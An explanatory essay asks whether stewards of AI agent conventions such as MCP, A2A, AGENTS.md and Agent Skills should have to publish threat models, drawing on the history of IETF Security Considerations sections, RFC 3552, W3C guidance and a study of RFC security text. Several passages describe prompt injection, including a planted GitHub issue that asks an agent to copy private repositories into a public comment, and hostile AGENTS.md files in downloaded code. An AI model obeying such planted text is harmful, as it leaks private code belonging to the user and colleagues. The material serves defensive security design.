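# Should agent interoperability conventions be required to document threat models?

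## What are agent conventions, and what is a threat model?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools and acting on their results. A tool can be almost anything that software can reach, such as a search engine, a calendar, a company database or the command line of the user's computer. Without a shared protocol for connecting models to tools, developers need a separate connector for every pairing of the two, as *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains in its security analysis of one such protocol. Ten models and a hundred tools would need a thousand connectors without a common protocol but only 110 with one, because each model and each tool would need just one connector.

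An agent convention is any shared format or protocol that people use to configure agents, or that agents use to work with tools or communicate with one another, whether or not a standards body has adopted it. Conventions range from network protocols with long specifications to little more than an agreed file name.

Publishers of conventions decide part of how many products will behave, including under attack. Since 1993, RFCs, the numbered documents in which internet standards appear, have had to include a Security Considerations section. It is an open question whether publishers of agent conventions should have to write something similar or something stricter. The stricter option is a threat model, which is a written account of a system, who might attack it, what could go wrong, what the design does about it, and what risk remains.

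### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to summarise the open issues in a GitHub repository. A repository stores a project's code, and issues are the bug reports and requests that people post there. The agent gets the issues through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data.

MCP has names for the pieces. The application the programmer types into is the host. For each outside service the host creates a client, a component that handles the connection to that service alone. At the other end is a server, a program that offers tools and data, and it may run on the programmer's own machine or on somebody else's. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, which the official Model Context Protocol (2026) overview walks through, the exchange goes roughly like this:

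1. The client may ask the server which protocol versions and features it supports. It can skip this step, because every request carries the version number anyway.
2. The client asks for a list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs that the tool accepts.
3. The host puts these into one list with the tools of every other connected server, and the model gets the whole list.
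4. The model picks a tool, say one named "list_issues", and fills in the inputs: this repository, open issues only. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right server.
5. The server fetches the issues, using the access that the programmer has granted it, and returns them as text.
6. The host adds that text to the conversation. The model reads it and writes the summary.

If the repository contains a file named AGENTS.md, a coding agent first reads it into the conversation as standing instructions for the project, such as how to format code, how to build the software, and which tests to run. The format has no required fields and allows any headings, according to a guide by the toolmaker Augment Code. If two such files conflict, the one nearest to the file being edited takes precedence, and anything the user types overrides both.

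A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. Its main file is named SKILL.md, and it sometimes includes scripts and reference documents. According to the Agent Skills site, an agent loads skills in stages. At startup it reads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, it reads the whole SKILL.md, and it may then run the scripts. A team could put its method for sorting issues in a skill, and the agent would open it when the programmer asked for the summary. AGENTS.md and SKILL.md are both agent configuration files, since an agent reads their text as instructions.

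The programmer's agent might also use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to pass the job to another agent, such as one at another company that specializes in sorting bug reports. The first agent fetches the other's agent card, a document listing what that agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. It then authenticates and sends a message. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task, which can pause while the remote agent asks for more information and which ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The remote agent will often use MCP to reach its own tools, an arrangement the A2A documentation describes. The first agent cannot observe this. Lotfi and colleagues call the principle opaque execution. It lets companies cooperate without exposing their internal workings, but it also prevents the first agent from checking what the remote agent did with the task or the data.

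### Who made them and who decides

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and two months later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. OpenAI developed AGENTS.md to give its coding agent, Codex, a predictable place to find a project's instructions (OpenAI, 2025), and released the format in August 2025. Anthropic introduced skills that October and published the format as an open standard in December.

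The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now hosts all four conventions. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded it in December 2025 as a fund under the Linux Foundation, and MCP and AGENTS.md were among its first projects. A2A joined on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Agent Skills followed on 22 October. By then people had published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

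The foundation's board decides on money, members and new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement. The steward of a convention, meaning the organisation that maintains it and decides on changes, is therefore in practice a small group inside the project. The Model Context Protocol governance page describes the process for MCP. Anyone who wants to change the specification submits a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). A group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision. All of them serve as individuals, and companies have no seats. Agent Skills will have a steering committee with members from several organisations, writes Angie Jones, the foundation's vice-president, in *Agent Skills*. A formal proposal process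 was still only on the roadmap when Anthropic donated the format.

### Text that acts as a command

An ordinary program that fetched the same issues would treat them as data. It might sort them by date, and it would display an issue reading "delete all files" without acting on it. A language model has no fixed division between data and commands. It receives the programmer's request, the AGENTS.md file, the tool descriptions and the issues as text in one conversation, and bases its next action on that text.

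Strangers can post issues on a public repository. Suppose one posts an issue that ends with a request to open the reader's private repositories and paste the contents into a public comment. If an agent reads the issue and complies, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that places text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Developers train models to resist such text, which makes these attacks succeed less often but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

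The damage could be large because the agent acts with the programmer's privileges rather than the stranger's. The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes this setting in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). When a user grants the GitHub MCP server blanket access, its tools may be able to read and write across both private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy sensitive material from a private repository into a public one without the user's knowledge. The NSA also warns that one agent's output can become another agent's instructions, which would carry an injection from the programmer's agent to any agent downstream.

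Security engineers use the term trust boundary for a point where data or control passes between parties with different privileges or interests. The issue summary has several, including one between the host and the GitHub server and another between the programmer's agent and the outside company's. MCP's design accounts for such boundaries. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, the host enforces consent and keeps the full conversation, and servers should not see the whole conversation or one another.

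Those are boundaries between programs, and the stranger's issue violates none of them. It arrives through the right tool, from the right server, in a well-formed message. The boundary that matters is between the person who wrote the issue and the person the agent works for, and it falls in step 6, after the protocol's part is over. MCP covers the exchange of context but leaves the model's use of that context to each application. It is therefore debatable whether a threat model for MCP would have to cover step 6, although most of the harm in this example happens there.

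Configuration files make trusted instructions even harder to distinguish from untrusted text, because agents are supposed to follow them. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains how Codex searches a project's folders for such files and treats their contents as instructions. A programmer who downloads a stranger's repository gets the stranger's AGENTS.md along with the code.

### The parts of a threat model

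A threat model has five parts. For the issue summary, a very short one might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System | A host, a model and a GitHub server that holds the programmer's access token. The issues come from anyone with an account. |
| Affected people | The programmer, and colleagues whose private code the token opens. |
| Threats | A stranger plants text in an issue, and the agent copies private files into a public comment. |
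| Responses | The token covers one repository and permits reading only. The host asks the programmer before any other tool sends data out. |
| Residual risk | Planted text can still distort the summary. A programmer who approves every prompt from habit loses the second protection. |

Residual risk, the threat that remains after the design's defences, is the part of a threat model that a publisher has least reason to volunteer. Anyone building on the convention needs this part most, because they have to deal with the remaining threat themselves.

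A threat model depends heavily on how it describes the attacker. Lotfi and colleagues describe theirs in a paragraph. The attacker cannot break standard cryptography, but knows the whole A2A specification, holds valid credentials and sends only messages that the protocol allows. It may pose as the client, the remote agent or a go-between. A digital signature on an agent card offers little protection against this attacker, who can sign a false description under a genuine name. The same signature would help a good deal against an impostor with no credentials. If a specification includes signatures without describing the attacker, readers have to guess which case the designers had in mind.

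Several other documents resemble a threat model but serve a different purpose. A risk score, for example, ranks dangers that someone has already identified, usually by likelihood and impact. A rating of "high" doesn't show a designer how the attack works. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) first examines the architecture and trust assumptions of four protocols, then rates twelve risks across the creation, operation and update of a system.

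A list of good practices gives implementers steps to follow. For example, the NSA recommends choosing MCP servers that are still maintained. This is sound advice, and a company can follow it without considering who might attack. But when circumstances change, implementers can't tell from a bare list which items no longer matter or what is missing, because it doesn't include the reason for each item.

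A vulnerability report describes a flaw in a particular product. For example, CVE-2025-49596, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, covers MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers. The program accepted unverified input, which let attackers run their own code, until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. A threat model can be written before any flaw is known or any product exists.

In a security audit, reviewers examine a system, often one company's code at one date. An audit can show whether the code conforms to the specification, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that testing an implementation cannot reveal gaps in the specification itself, which every compliant product inherits. Auditors can start from a threat model. Without one, they have to decide for themselves what the system should withstand.

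### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

A specification is a document in which a steward explains how a protocol or format works and what implementations must do. Its rules are called normative requirements, and writers use capitalized keywords from RFC 2119 to show how binding each one is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, so a product that ignores it does not conform. SHOULD allows an exception if the implementer has a good reason and has weighed the consequences. MAY means the item is optional.

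All three terms occur within a few lines of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, in a passage on authorization servers, the programs that issue access tokens. These servers SHOULD redirect a user automatically only to an address they trust. If they don't trust the address, they MAY inform the user and let the user decide. They also MUST "consider the security implications" of one method of identifying clients. MUST is the strongest of the three terms, but here it applies to the rule that is hardest to check, because no outsider can test whether a company considered something. A rule that stewards MUST consider threats would have the same weakness, which is one reason to require a written document instead.

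The choice of word also affects who is at fault when something goes wrong. A company that leaves out a protection marked MAY has still conformed to the specification. Lotfi and colleagues therefore assume that every party obeys each MUST and SHOULD and switches on every optional safeguard. If an attack still works, the fault is in the specification.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a threat model is useful is mostly an empirical question. Designers who write one may find faults earlier, and implementers who read one may build safer products. Much of the benefit may come from the writing, so a threat model could be useful even if it is never published.

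Someone who thinks threat models are useful can still oppose making their publication a condition of issuing a convention. Compulsory documents tend to fill up with boilerplate, and they take time from small groups of maintainers. A condition also has to apply at a specific point. For MCP, that point could be the maintainers' vote on a SEP. AGENTS.md had no such point on its way to becoming a standard. According to *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026), no vendor forced it and no committee voted it in, and other companies' tools simply began to read the file. Agent Skills was an open standard under Anthropic's stewardship for ten months. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source office (GWU OSPO), observed that people made proposals during that time in a GitHub discussion thread, with no technical charter or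 release schedule, so it is hard to say when a threat model would have been due.

The Agentic AI Foundation could enforce such a condition on new projects by asking for a threat model before approving them, but it has promised its existing projects that they will run their own technical affairs. Some conventions are also developed outside the foundation. Agent Plugins, an open specification for packaging skills and MCP servers together, has its own steering committee and has not applied to join, according to Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*. A buyer, a regulator or a large host application might have more influence over a format like that than any foundation does.

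## How did internet standards bodies make security analysis compulsory?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the internet's technical standards. Its working groups draft the specifications, a steering group decides whether to approve them, and an office called the RFC Editor publishes them. The requirement to discuss security began as one item in the RFC Editor's layout instructions. The IETF took another ten years to settle what the discussion should contain.

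### One sentence in 1993

The first RFC with a section on security was RFC 1060, *Assigned Numbers* (Reynolds and Postel, 1990), a register of the code numbers that internet protocols use. In that section, Reynolds and Postel wrote that security issues "are not discussed in this memo". Other authors soon adopted the heading, although no rule required it, according to *Thou Shalt Discuss Security* (Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues, 2019).

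Jon Postel, who edited the RFC series, made a security section compulsory in October 1993. His *Instructions to RFC Authors* (RFC 1543; Postel, 1993) is mostly a style guide, with rules such as a 72-character line limit and a ban on footnotes. A single sentence in it required every RFC to include, near its end, a discussion of the security of its main protocol or procedure.

Postel didn't specify what the security discussion should cover or whether "none" was an acceptable answer. His own example suggests that it was. In the security section of RFC 1543, he wrote that the memo "raises no security issues" and referred readers to section 6, which covers introductions, although the rule on security is in section 8.

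RFC 1543 was an informational memo, not a standard, but Postel could enforce it because he controlled publication. He reviewed documents before they became RFCs and usually sent them back to their authors if they broke the format rules. The rule was easy to apply because an editor can spot a missing section without knowing anything about security. Whitaker and colleagues describe the rule as "simply worded" but "effectively enforced".

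RFC 2223 (Postel and Reynolds, 1997), a new edition of *Instructions to RFC Authors*, left the instruction unchanged. Later writers often cite this edition as the source of the requirement, which may be why some get the date wrong. For example, *Methodology for Researching Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden and Mills, 2020) cites RFC 2223 and dates the requirement to 1998, five years late.

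### Ten years to define the contents

In early 1997 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's overall design, held a security workshop. Participants agreed that no new protocol should make the internet less secure overall. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Atkinson, 1997) turned the workshop's results into draft advice for RFC authors.

Atkinson wanted the section to make a document's editor reflect on security and to give readers a clear understanding of the threats, the defences and the remaining risk. He suggested, for example, that an RFC on TCP, the protocol that sets up most internet connections, should mention floods of fake connection requests. He also suggested that an RFC on HTTP, the protocol of the web, should warn that eavesdroppers could obtain credit card numbers.

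Atkinson also proposed counting a threat as legitimate if that class of attack appeared in an advisory from CERT, an organisation that published security warnings, or if the attack was known from magazine articles or conference papers. This test would have covered newly published attacks without anyone having to amend it. But the draft was plainly unfinished. It had no Security Considerations section, one definition was marked "TBD", and Atkinson had left notes in brackets about a missing outline and a badly organised section.

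The IETF's next step, RFC 3365, *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, published in August 2002, concerned protocols more than the text about them. The document list of the IETF's *Security Area Open Meeting (saag)* classes it as a Best Current Practice, the category in which the IETF records its agreed ways of working. Under the 1993 rule, an author could comply by describing a protocol with no protection and admitting this in the security section. Requiring strong security in the protocol itself rules this out for standards.

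*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) followed in July 2003 as RFC 3552, also a Best Current Practice. Rescorla and Korver began by observing that existing sections had been "relatively weak". They kept Atkinson's title and several of his paragraphs almost word for word, including those on residual risk and on "due diligence" in describing threats, but replaced his open-ended test with a minimum list of attacks.

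### What RFC 3552 obliges authors to write

Rescorla and Korver don't require a protocol to withstand every attack. They require its authors to consider as many as possible and to be explicit about the result. Some of the duties carry a capitalized MUST, while others have only an ordinary "should":

| Topic | Force | What authors write |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | MUST | Which attacks are out of scope, and why. Of the rest, which ones the protocol stops and which ones succeed. |
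| Named attacks | MUST | An account of at least seven kinds, listed below. |
| Authentication | MUST | The assumptions on which its security rests. |
| Borrowed security | MUST | What protection the protocol expects from another protocol underneath it. |
| Setting | MUST | Threats on the global internet with no firewalls, even if only to justify leaving them out of scope. |
| Cryptography | should | Which data it protects, and in what way. |
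| Residual risk | should | What can still happen to users and operators after the defences are in place. |
| Misapplication | should | What could go wrong if people use the protocol for something it doesn't suit. |

The seven attacks all concern messages travelling over a network:

- **Eavesdropping:** the attacker reads the messages, and may find a password or a card number in them.
- **Replay:** the attacker records a message and sends it again. This works even on encrypted messages. Somebody who captures an encrypted purchase order and resends it can cause a second purchase without ever reading the first.
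- **Insertion:** the attacker forges a new message, often with a false sender's address.
- **Deletion:** the attacker stops a message from arriving.
- **Modification:** the attacker changes a message on its way.
- **Man-in-the-middle:** the attacker sits between two parties and poses to each as the other.
- **Denial of service:** the attacker overloads a machine or makes it crash, so that legitimate users can't reach it.

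An author can put any of these out of scope but must explain why. Rescorla and Korver wrote this into the rule as "(and why!)". An author who wrote only that eavesdropping was out of scope would have met Postel's 1993 requirement but not this one. The explanation also lets later readers check whether the exclusion still applies. If a designer excluded eavesdropping because the protocol would only run inside one building, anyone who uses it across the internet knows that the exclusion no longer holds.

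Rescorla and Korver don't let authors assume a firewall will protect a protocol, because protocols designed for closed networks often end up on the open internet, networks that look isolated may have a connection somewhere, and insiders are already behind the firewall. They also reject the common shortcut of saying that a protocol should run over some secure lower layer. Authors who rely on such a layer have to specify what it must provide and what security the combination has.

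A model paragraph about Unix passwords shows how frank security analyses are expected to be about authentication. It states that the system's security depends entirely on how hard it is to guess or obtain a password of at most eight characters. It then describes how an attacker would obtain one and names a program that cracks them.

In RFC 3552, a "threat model" is narrower than the five-part document described earlier. Rescorla and Korver use the term for an account of what an attacker can do, written to establish which threats are in scope. Their default model for the internet assumes that the attacker controls the network but not the computers at either end. The Security Considerations section that they ask for comes closer to the five parts. It covers threats and responses well, and the rest of the RFC it appears in describes the system. It is weaker on the people affected, whom it treats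 only as users and operators, and on residual risk, which only "should" be described. That weaker wording is strange, since publishers have little reason to disclose residual risk.

The longest worked example in RFC 3552 is email. The original specification of SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, had no security section because it predated the rule requiring one. Its successor, RFC 2821, had a detailed section, which begins by stating that mail is inherently insecure and that even fairly casual users can forge a sender. Rescorla and Korver reprinted that section with comments and added what they thought was missing, including denial of service and spam. They point out that SMTP cannot distinguish spam from other mail, because a spam message is also valid. The stranger's GitHub issue in the earlier example was valid in the same way. They still described what server operators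 could do about spam, such as blocking known spammers and refusing to relay mail for strangers.

### Revisions that lapsed

RFC 3552 (Rescorla and Korver) has remained the general guidance for 23 years. RFC 9416 updated it in 2023, but only on how protocols choose temporary identifying numbers. Attempts at a broader revision have failed.

Nir and Westerlund (2016) tried to replace the whole 2003 text with a new document, also titled *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. They posted one version in August 2016, and it expired the following February. Its abstract repeats the 2003 abstract word for word, including the remark that security sections have been relatively weak.

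Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread [sic] model*, proposed several possible changes, all more modest. The smallest would have altered one paragraph so that designers also considered what happens when the other party to an exchange is compromised or acts against the user's interests. Larger ones would have added advice on limiting the damage from stolen keys and on preventing observers from inferring information from the size of encrypted messages. They argued that any change had to be brief, because IETF participants "cannot in general be expected to devote huge amounts of time" to their security text. The second version, Arkko and Farrell (2021), expired in August 2021.

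In March 2020, McFadden and Mills proposed a study of the existing sections before any rewrite of the guidelines. They had begun by counting words, and found no significant rewording after major security incidents.

Both failed attempts at revision were individual drafts. No working group had adopted them and no member of the steering group was responsible for them, so nobody had a duty to finish the work. Lack of interest doesn't explain the failures very well, since Arkko and Farrell thank dozens of people for comments and Eric Rescorla himself contributed much of their new text. Keeping a documentation rule in force seems to be much easier than keeping its contents up to date.

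### Who checks a draft

An RFC starts as an Internet-Draft. Anyone can post one, and it expires after six months unless its authors revise it. For a draft on the way to becoming a standard, the checks on its security section go roughly like this:

1. The authors compare the draft with the formal requirements. The *Checklist for Internet-Drafts (IDs) submitted for RFC publication* (2008) includes Security Considerations among the standard sections, next to the introduction.
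2. The working group can ask for early reviews from directorates, which are panels of volunteer specialists. The Security Directorate is one of them.
3. When the group considers the draft finished, it submits it to the steering group. The steering group's members are called area directors, and each looks after one field, such as routing or security. One of them takes charge of the draft and opens a last call, in which the whole IETF can comment.
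4. A member of the Security Directorate reads the draft and sends a public review, with a verdict such as "Ready" or "Has issues".
5. The steering group votes. Any area director can enter a formal objection, called a Discuss, which blocks the document until the authors resolve it or the director withdraws it.
6. The RFC Editor edits the approved text and publishes it.

The reviewers in step 4 cannot block a draft. According to the standard preamble to their reviews, reproduced in *Secdir last call review of draft-murchison-rfc8536bis-12* (Roca, 2024), their comments are mainly for the security area directors, and authors should treat them like any other last-call comments. Roca rated that draft "Ready" but noted that it only briefly mentioned an earlier RFC that discusses security in great detail. The area directors can insist that problems found by the reviewers be fixed, and they also judge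 the design itself. According to Rescorla and Korver, the steering group will generally refuse a standards-track protocol that has no strong authentication, however well its authors document the gap.

The Security Directorate aims to review every IETF document that the steering group processes. RFCs also come from other sources, including independent authors, through separate streams. Every RFC must include a security considerations section, even if it comes from a stream that the directorate doesn't routinely review.

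The system depends on volunteers finding time. *Guidelines for Considering Operations and Management in IETF Specifications* (Farrel, Claise and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. The draft's public log shows that in January 2026 the person shepherding it asked twelve specialist teams for early reviews. One team declined. The Security Directorate's first choice of reviewer turned down the job in February, four weeks after the deadline, and the directorate's review arrived on 4 March, 40 days late. The delay did little harm because the draft was still changing.

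A draft without a security section fails the formal requirements and cannot become an RFC until it has one. A one-sentence section may well pass, since some documents have little to discuss and a short statement can be accurate. The entire security section in Arkko and Farrell's draft reads: "The entire memo covers the security considerations."

Reviewers can object to a short statement that is wrong. In *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-03*, McCall (2026) pointed out that the draft on network operations was described as introducing no new security concerns but went on to introduce several. She suggested moving that material to the chapter on security management and leaving a sentence that denied any new concerns and pointed to the chapter. She cited RFC 2223, the 1997 edition of Postel's instructions, as a precedent for this wording. The security section in the draft's September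 revision can't be longer than a few lines, because it shares a page with the start of three others. Postel's formula is still in use after 33 years, but somebody with security expertise now checks whether it is true.

### A second compulsory section

The draft that McCall reviewed would add a requirement that specifications include an Operational Considerations section on how people will deploy, run and manage a protocol. The draft presents the security section as the model, so the debate about it is also about whether the 1993 rule is worth copying.

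The scope of the proposed requirement has changed several times. Slides from a November 2025 IETF session show that it widened from all new standards-track RFCs to all new RFCs that the IETF produces. The latest revision of *Guidelines for Considering Operations and Management in IETF Specifications* (Claise, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), dated 24 September 2026, limits the requirement to documents that specify a new protocol or extension, or describe how to use one, and exempts documents on policy or process. The draft is still a proposal. The working group has submitted it to the steering group, which had it under expert review in October 2026 with no date for a decision.

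The harshest criticism came in January from the transport area's reviewer. Eggert (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-01*, responded to the new requirement with "Oh please no" and rated the draft "Not ready". He argued that reviewers can already ask for operational text where a specification needs it, that the draft gave no evidence for imposing the work on everyone, and that the requirement would slow down an organisation already known for being slow. He added that even the security section is unnecessary in quite a few specifications.

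Claise and colleagues keep the requirement, but authors who find nothing to report can meet it with a set sentence saying so and a brief reason, so that leaving something out is a "deliberate and documented decision". This is stricter than Postel's rule, which let authors deny any issues without giving a reason. It also answers part of Eggert's complaint, since a sentence and a reason take little effort to write. But it doesn't answer his request for evidence, and such an easy option invites boilerplate. Claise and colleagues recommend a fixed position for the section partly to help people build tools that detect it, though such tools couldn't confirm that anyone had thought about the contents.

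Two of the draft's examples differ in whether required documentation would have helped. The designers of RSVP, a protocol for reserving network capacity, needed every router along a path to inspect certain messages, and they overlooked that routers couldn't do this with ordinary traffic. A required section on what a protocol requires of other equipment might have exposed the problem. Flap damping, a technique that suppresses network routes which keep appearing and disappearing, sometimes cut off destinations that were still reachable, and many operators left it switched off. Claise and colleagues concede that this came to light only through experience at scale, and that little that could have been written at design time would have changed the outcome. Security faults presumably also divide into those that designers could identify in advance and those that emerge only in use, and a documentation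 rule can help only with the first group.

### Compulsory review and voluntary threat models at W3C

By contrast, the firmest requirement at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, is review. Before a specification can advance to the later stages, its working group must show that the specification has received wide review. This includes horizontal review, in which specialist groups check matters that affect every specification, such as security, privacy and accessibility.

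Working groups prepare for review by answering a questionnaire on security and privacy. According to the questionnaire, specifications "should" include Security Considerations and Privacy Considerations sections. This is weaker than the IETF's "must", although a group that omits the sections can expect questions from its reviewers.

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) goes well beyond this, but it is only advice and does not currently require any W3C group to write a threat model. It is a draft note, dated 23 June 2026, that the Security Interest Group endorses but W3C and its members do not. Its chapter on writing a Security Considerations section is marked as incomplete.

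The guide builds the analysis around five questions, adapted from a four-question method by the security engineer Adam Shostack:

1. What does the specification define?
2. Who might use it or feel its effects?
3. What could go wrong, and what harm would follow?
4. How does the group respond to each threat, and where is that response written down?
5. Is the analysis sufficient for the stage that the specification has reached?

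One example in the guide is a feature that lets people confirm a payment in their browser. A shopper approves a request for 10 dollars, and the bank receives cryptographic proof of the approval. A dishonest merchant might show the shopper 10 dollars and later claim the shopper approved 100. The group would describe this threat, what the specification does about it, what it leaves to browsers and banks, and what could still go wrong.

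Answering the fourth question takes more precision than a typical security section offers. A group can eliminate a threat, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or accept it, and under the guide it should link each threat to the exact passage that deals with it. Suppose an attacker on the network could alter a request before it reaches the browser. The threat model should cite the rule that makes the feature available only on securely delivered pages, not just list the threat as "mitigated". A reviewer can then check whether that rule exists and whether it would work.

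The second question covers what RFC 3552 leaves out about affected people. The guide extends it to people who never use the technology, and includes the question of who is harmed when something goes wrong.

W3C's guide has no equivalent of the seven compulsory attacks. Its editors favour a short, well-chosen set of threats because they think developers won't absorb a table of hundreds. They are probably right about readers, but this approach leaves the choice of threats to the feature's designers, who may overlook the same dangers they missed during design, or prefer not to mention an awkward one. A fixed list requires authors to address each item, though it will gradually go out of date. W3C relies on horizontal reviewers to notice what is missing, and a written threat model makes that job easier because they don't have to reconstruct the designers' reasoning first.

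W3C's guide says groups should publish their threat models by default. A short one can go in the specification's Security Considerations section, and a longer one can be a separate document, summarized and linked in the specification. Some people worry that publication would teach attackers what to try. The guide's editors reply that few attackers are likely to read the document and change their behaviour, but they give no data for this. Their stronger argument is that people who build browsers and websites can only defend against a remaining threat if they know about it.

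The Security Interest Group has also published a first draft of a *Threat Model for the Web*. It covers the whole web platform, including the parts of a browser, what needs protection, where threats come from and which defences exist, such as keeping content from different sites apart. According to CADE's *W3C publishes draft threat model to guide security reviews of web standards*, this document is informative too, so it creates no technical requirements, and W3C doesn't expect it to become a formal standard. It is meant to give reviewers a common starting point, so that a group proposing a new browser feature could refer to the shared assumptions and concentrate on what its feature changes.

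## Did the requirement change what specifications say?

Almost every RFC now has a Security Considerations section, and the average section is about eight times as long as it was before the 1993 rule. It is harder to tell how much of this the rule caused, and whether the longer sections contain better analysis. The main evidence comes from Whitaker and colleagues, who analysed all 8,437 RFCs published between 1969 and August 2018.

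The study divided the RFCs into three periods: before Postel's mandate of October 1993, between the mandate and Rescorla and Korver's guidelines of July 2003, and after the guidelines. It used only the middle period as the baseline for judging the guidelines, because including older RFCs would have credited the guidelines with improvements that came ten years earlier.

### Six measures

Three of the measures describe the section itself: whether an RFC has one, how many words it contains, and how many of ten security topics it covers. Whitaker and colleagues took the topics from the headings of the security overview in RFC 3552 and listed keywords for each. A section counts as covering a topic if it contains any of that topic's keywords.

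The other three measures depend on deciding which paragraphs are about security, wherever in the RFC they appear. A paragraph counted if a security expert would recognize it as a warning about a possible security problem. For example, a paragraph on how an attacker could discover a device's identity by brute force counts, but one that reserves a range of code numbers for private use does not. Two of the researchers applied this test by hand to 1,100 random paragraphs and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.74 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

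The other 127,551 paragraphs were too many to label by hand, so the researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort text. They used it to estimate how much security text an RFC contains, how much of that text is in the section, and how much of the section is about security.

| Average | Before the mandate | Between mandate and guidelines | After the guidelines | Effect size, mandate | Effect size, guidelines |
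|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a section | 27% | 94% | 99% | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| Words in the section | 39 | 170 | 324 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Share of ten topics covered | 0.009 | 0.068 | 0.130 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Words of security text in the whole RFC | 319 | 952 | 1,277 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Share of security text inside the section | 24% | 29% | 33% | not significant | 0.15 |
| Share of the section that is about security | 88% | 85% | 83% | not significant | 0.11 (a fall) |

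The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual documents vary. The researchers follow the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The mandate therefore coincided with a very large change in whether RFCs had a section and a medium change in what the sections contained. The guidelines coincided with smaller changes on the first four measures in the table. On the last two, only the change after the guidelines was statistically significant, and it was small.

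Section lengths vary widely. The average section grew by 155 words after the guidelines, an effect size of 0.37, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 420 words. That is more than the length of an average section. A few very long sections pull the average up. One RFC's 115-word section ranked at the 51st percentile for length, so about half of all sections are shorter.

Security text also increased outside the section, which suggests that authors mostly didn't comply with the mandate by just moving existing warnings under the new heading. Even after the guidelines, two thirds of the security text was elsewhere in the document. Whitaker and colleagues don't say whether that is good. Programmers are less likely to miss a warning placed next to the feature it concerns, but reviewers who want to read all the security text have to search for it.

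### Little more than one topic in ten

A topic score of 0.130 means the average section since 2003 has touched on 1.3 of the ten topics. Before the mandate the average was 0.09 topics, so at least nine sections in ten touched on none. The relative increase is large, but coverage is still low. At least half of all sections in the study touched on one topic or none.

The score looks less bad next to the scores of the sections that Rescorla and Korver presented as models. One came from the specification of the Virtual Router Redundancy Protocol, which lets a backup router take over when another fails. That section covered two of the ten topics, which put it at the 72nd percentile. Many RFCs also have little to discuss, so a low score doesn't prove that a section is poor, and nobody should expect a good one to cover all ten topics.

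The email example shows what the score can detect. The security section in RFC 2821, the revised email specification, was longer than 96% of all sections, yet it covered one topic, and the classifier labeled only about half of its paragraphs as being about security. Rescorla and Korver's expanded version was twice as long and covered six topics. A reader would probably agree that the expanded version was more thorough.

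Keyword scores can be too high or too low. Naming an attack only to put it out of scope gets the same credit as analysing it for a page, and describing it in other words gets none. The keywords also come from RFC 3552, so authors who had read it would tend to use its vocabulary, which would raise their scores after 2003 even if their analysis was no better.

### Did the mandate cause the increase?

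The timing is the clearest reason to doubt that the requirement changed what specifications say. Whitaker and colleagues found that the share of RFCs with a security section rose from zero to over 90% within a year, before the requirement came out. They suggest that the requirement may have formalized an existing consensus, or that RFC authors knew it was coming and complied early.

The paper places the jump in the year before the mandate, but its own figures point to an earlier date. The first RFC with such a section was number 1060, in 1990, and the mandate was number 1543. If 27% of all RFCs before the mandate had the section, that is a little over 400 documents, all of them among the 483 numbers from 1060 up to the mandate. So about 85% of RFCs in those three years already had the heading. Advance notice of the rule seems unlikely to explain compliance that early. Postel's influence may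 explain more of it, since he controlled publication and could have encouraged the heading long before he required it.

The researchers point out that length and topic coverage, unlike the heading, rose only after the mandate's publication. The sections of 1990 to 1993 averaged 39 words, about a sentence or two, and authors then wrote several times as much. If a spreading habit had been the whole explanation, length should have grown along with the number of headings. This is the best evidence that the rule had an effect of its own.

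The higher average after October 1993 still falls well short of proof that the requirement changed what specifications say. Every measure of the amount of security text rose with the year of publication, and when a measure rises steadily for decades, its average after any date will be higher than its average before. A stronger test would have estimated the trend up to October 1993 and checked whether later figures departed from it, but this would have been difficult with only about three years of earlier sections.

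The figure for security text in the whole RFC has a longer but worse baseline, because it goes back to 1969, when RFCs were informal memos between researchers. The specifications of the 1990s would probably contain more security text than those memos with or without a mandate. The measure is also a total rather than a share, so it goes up whenever RFCs get longer.

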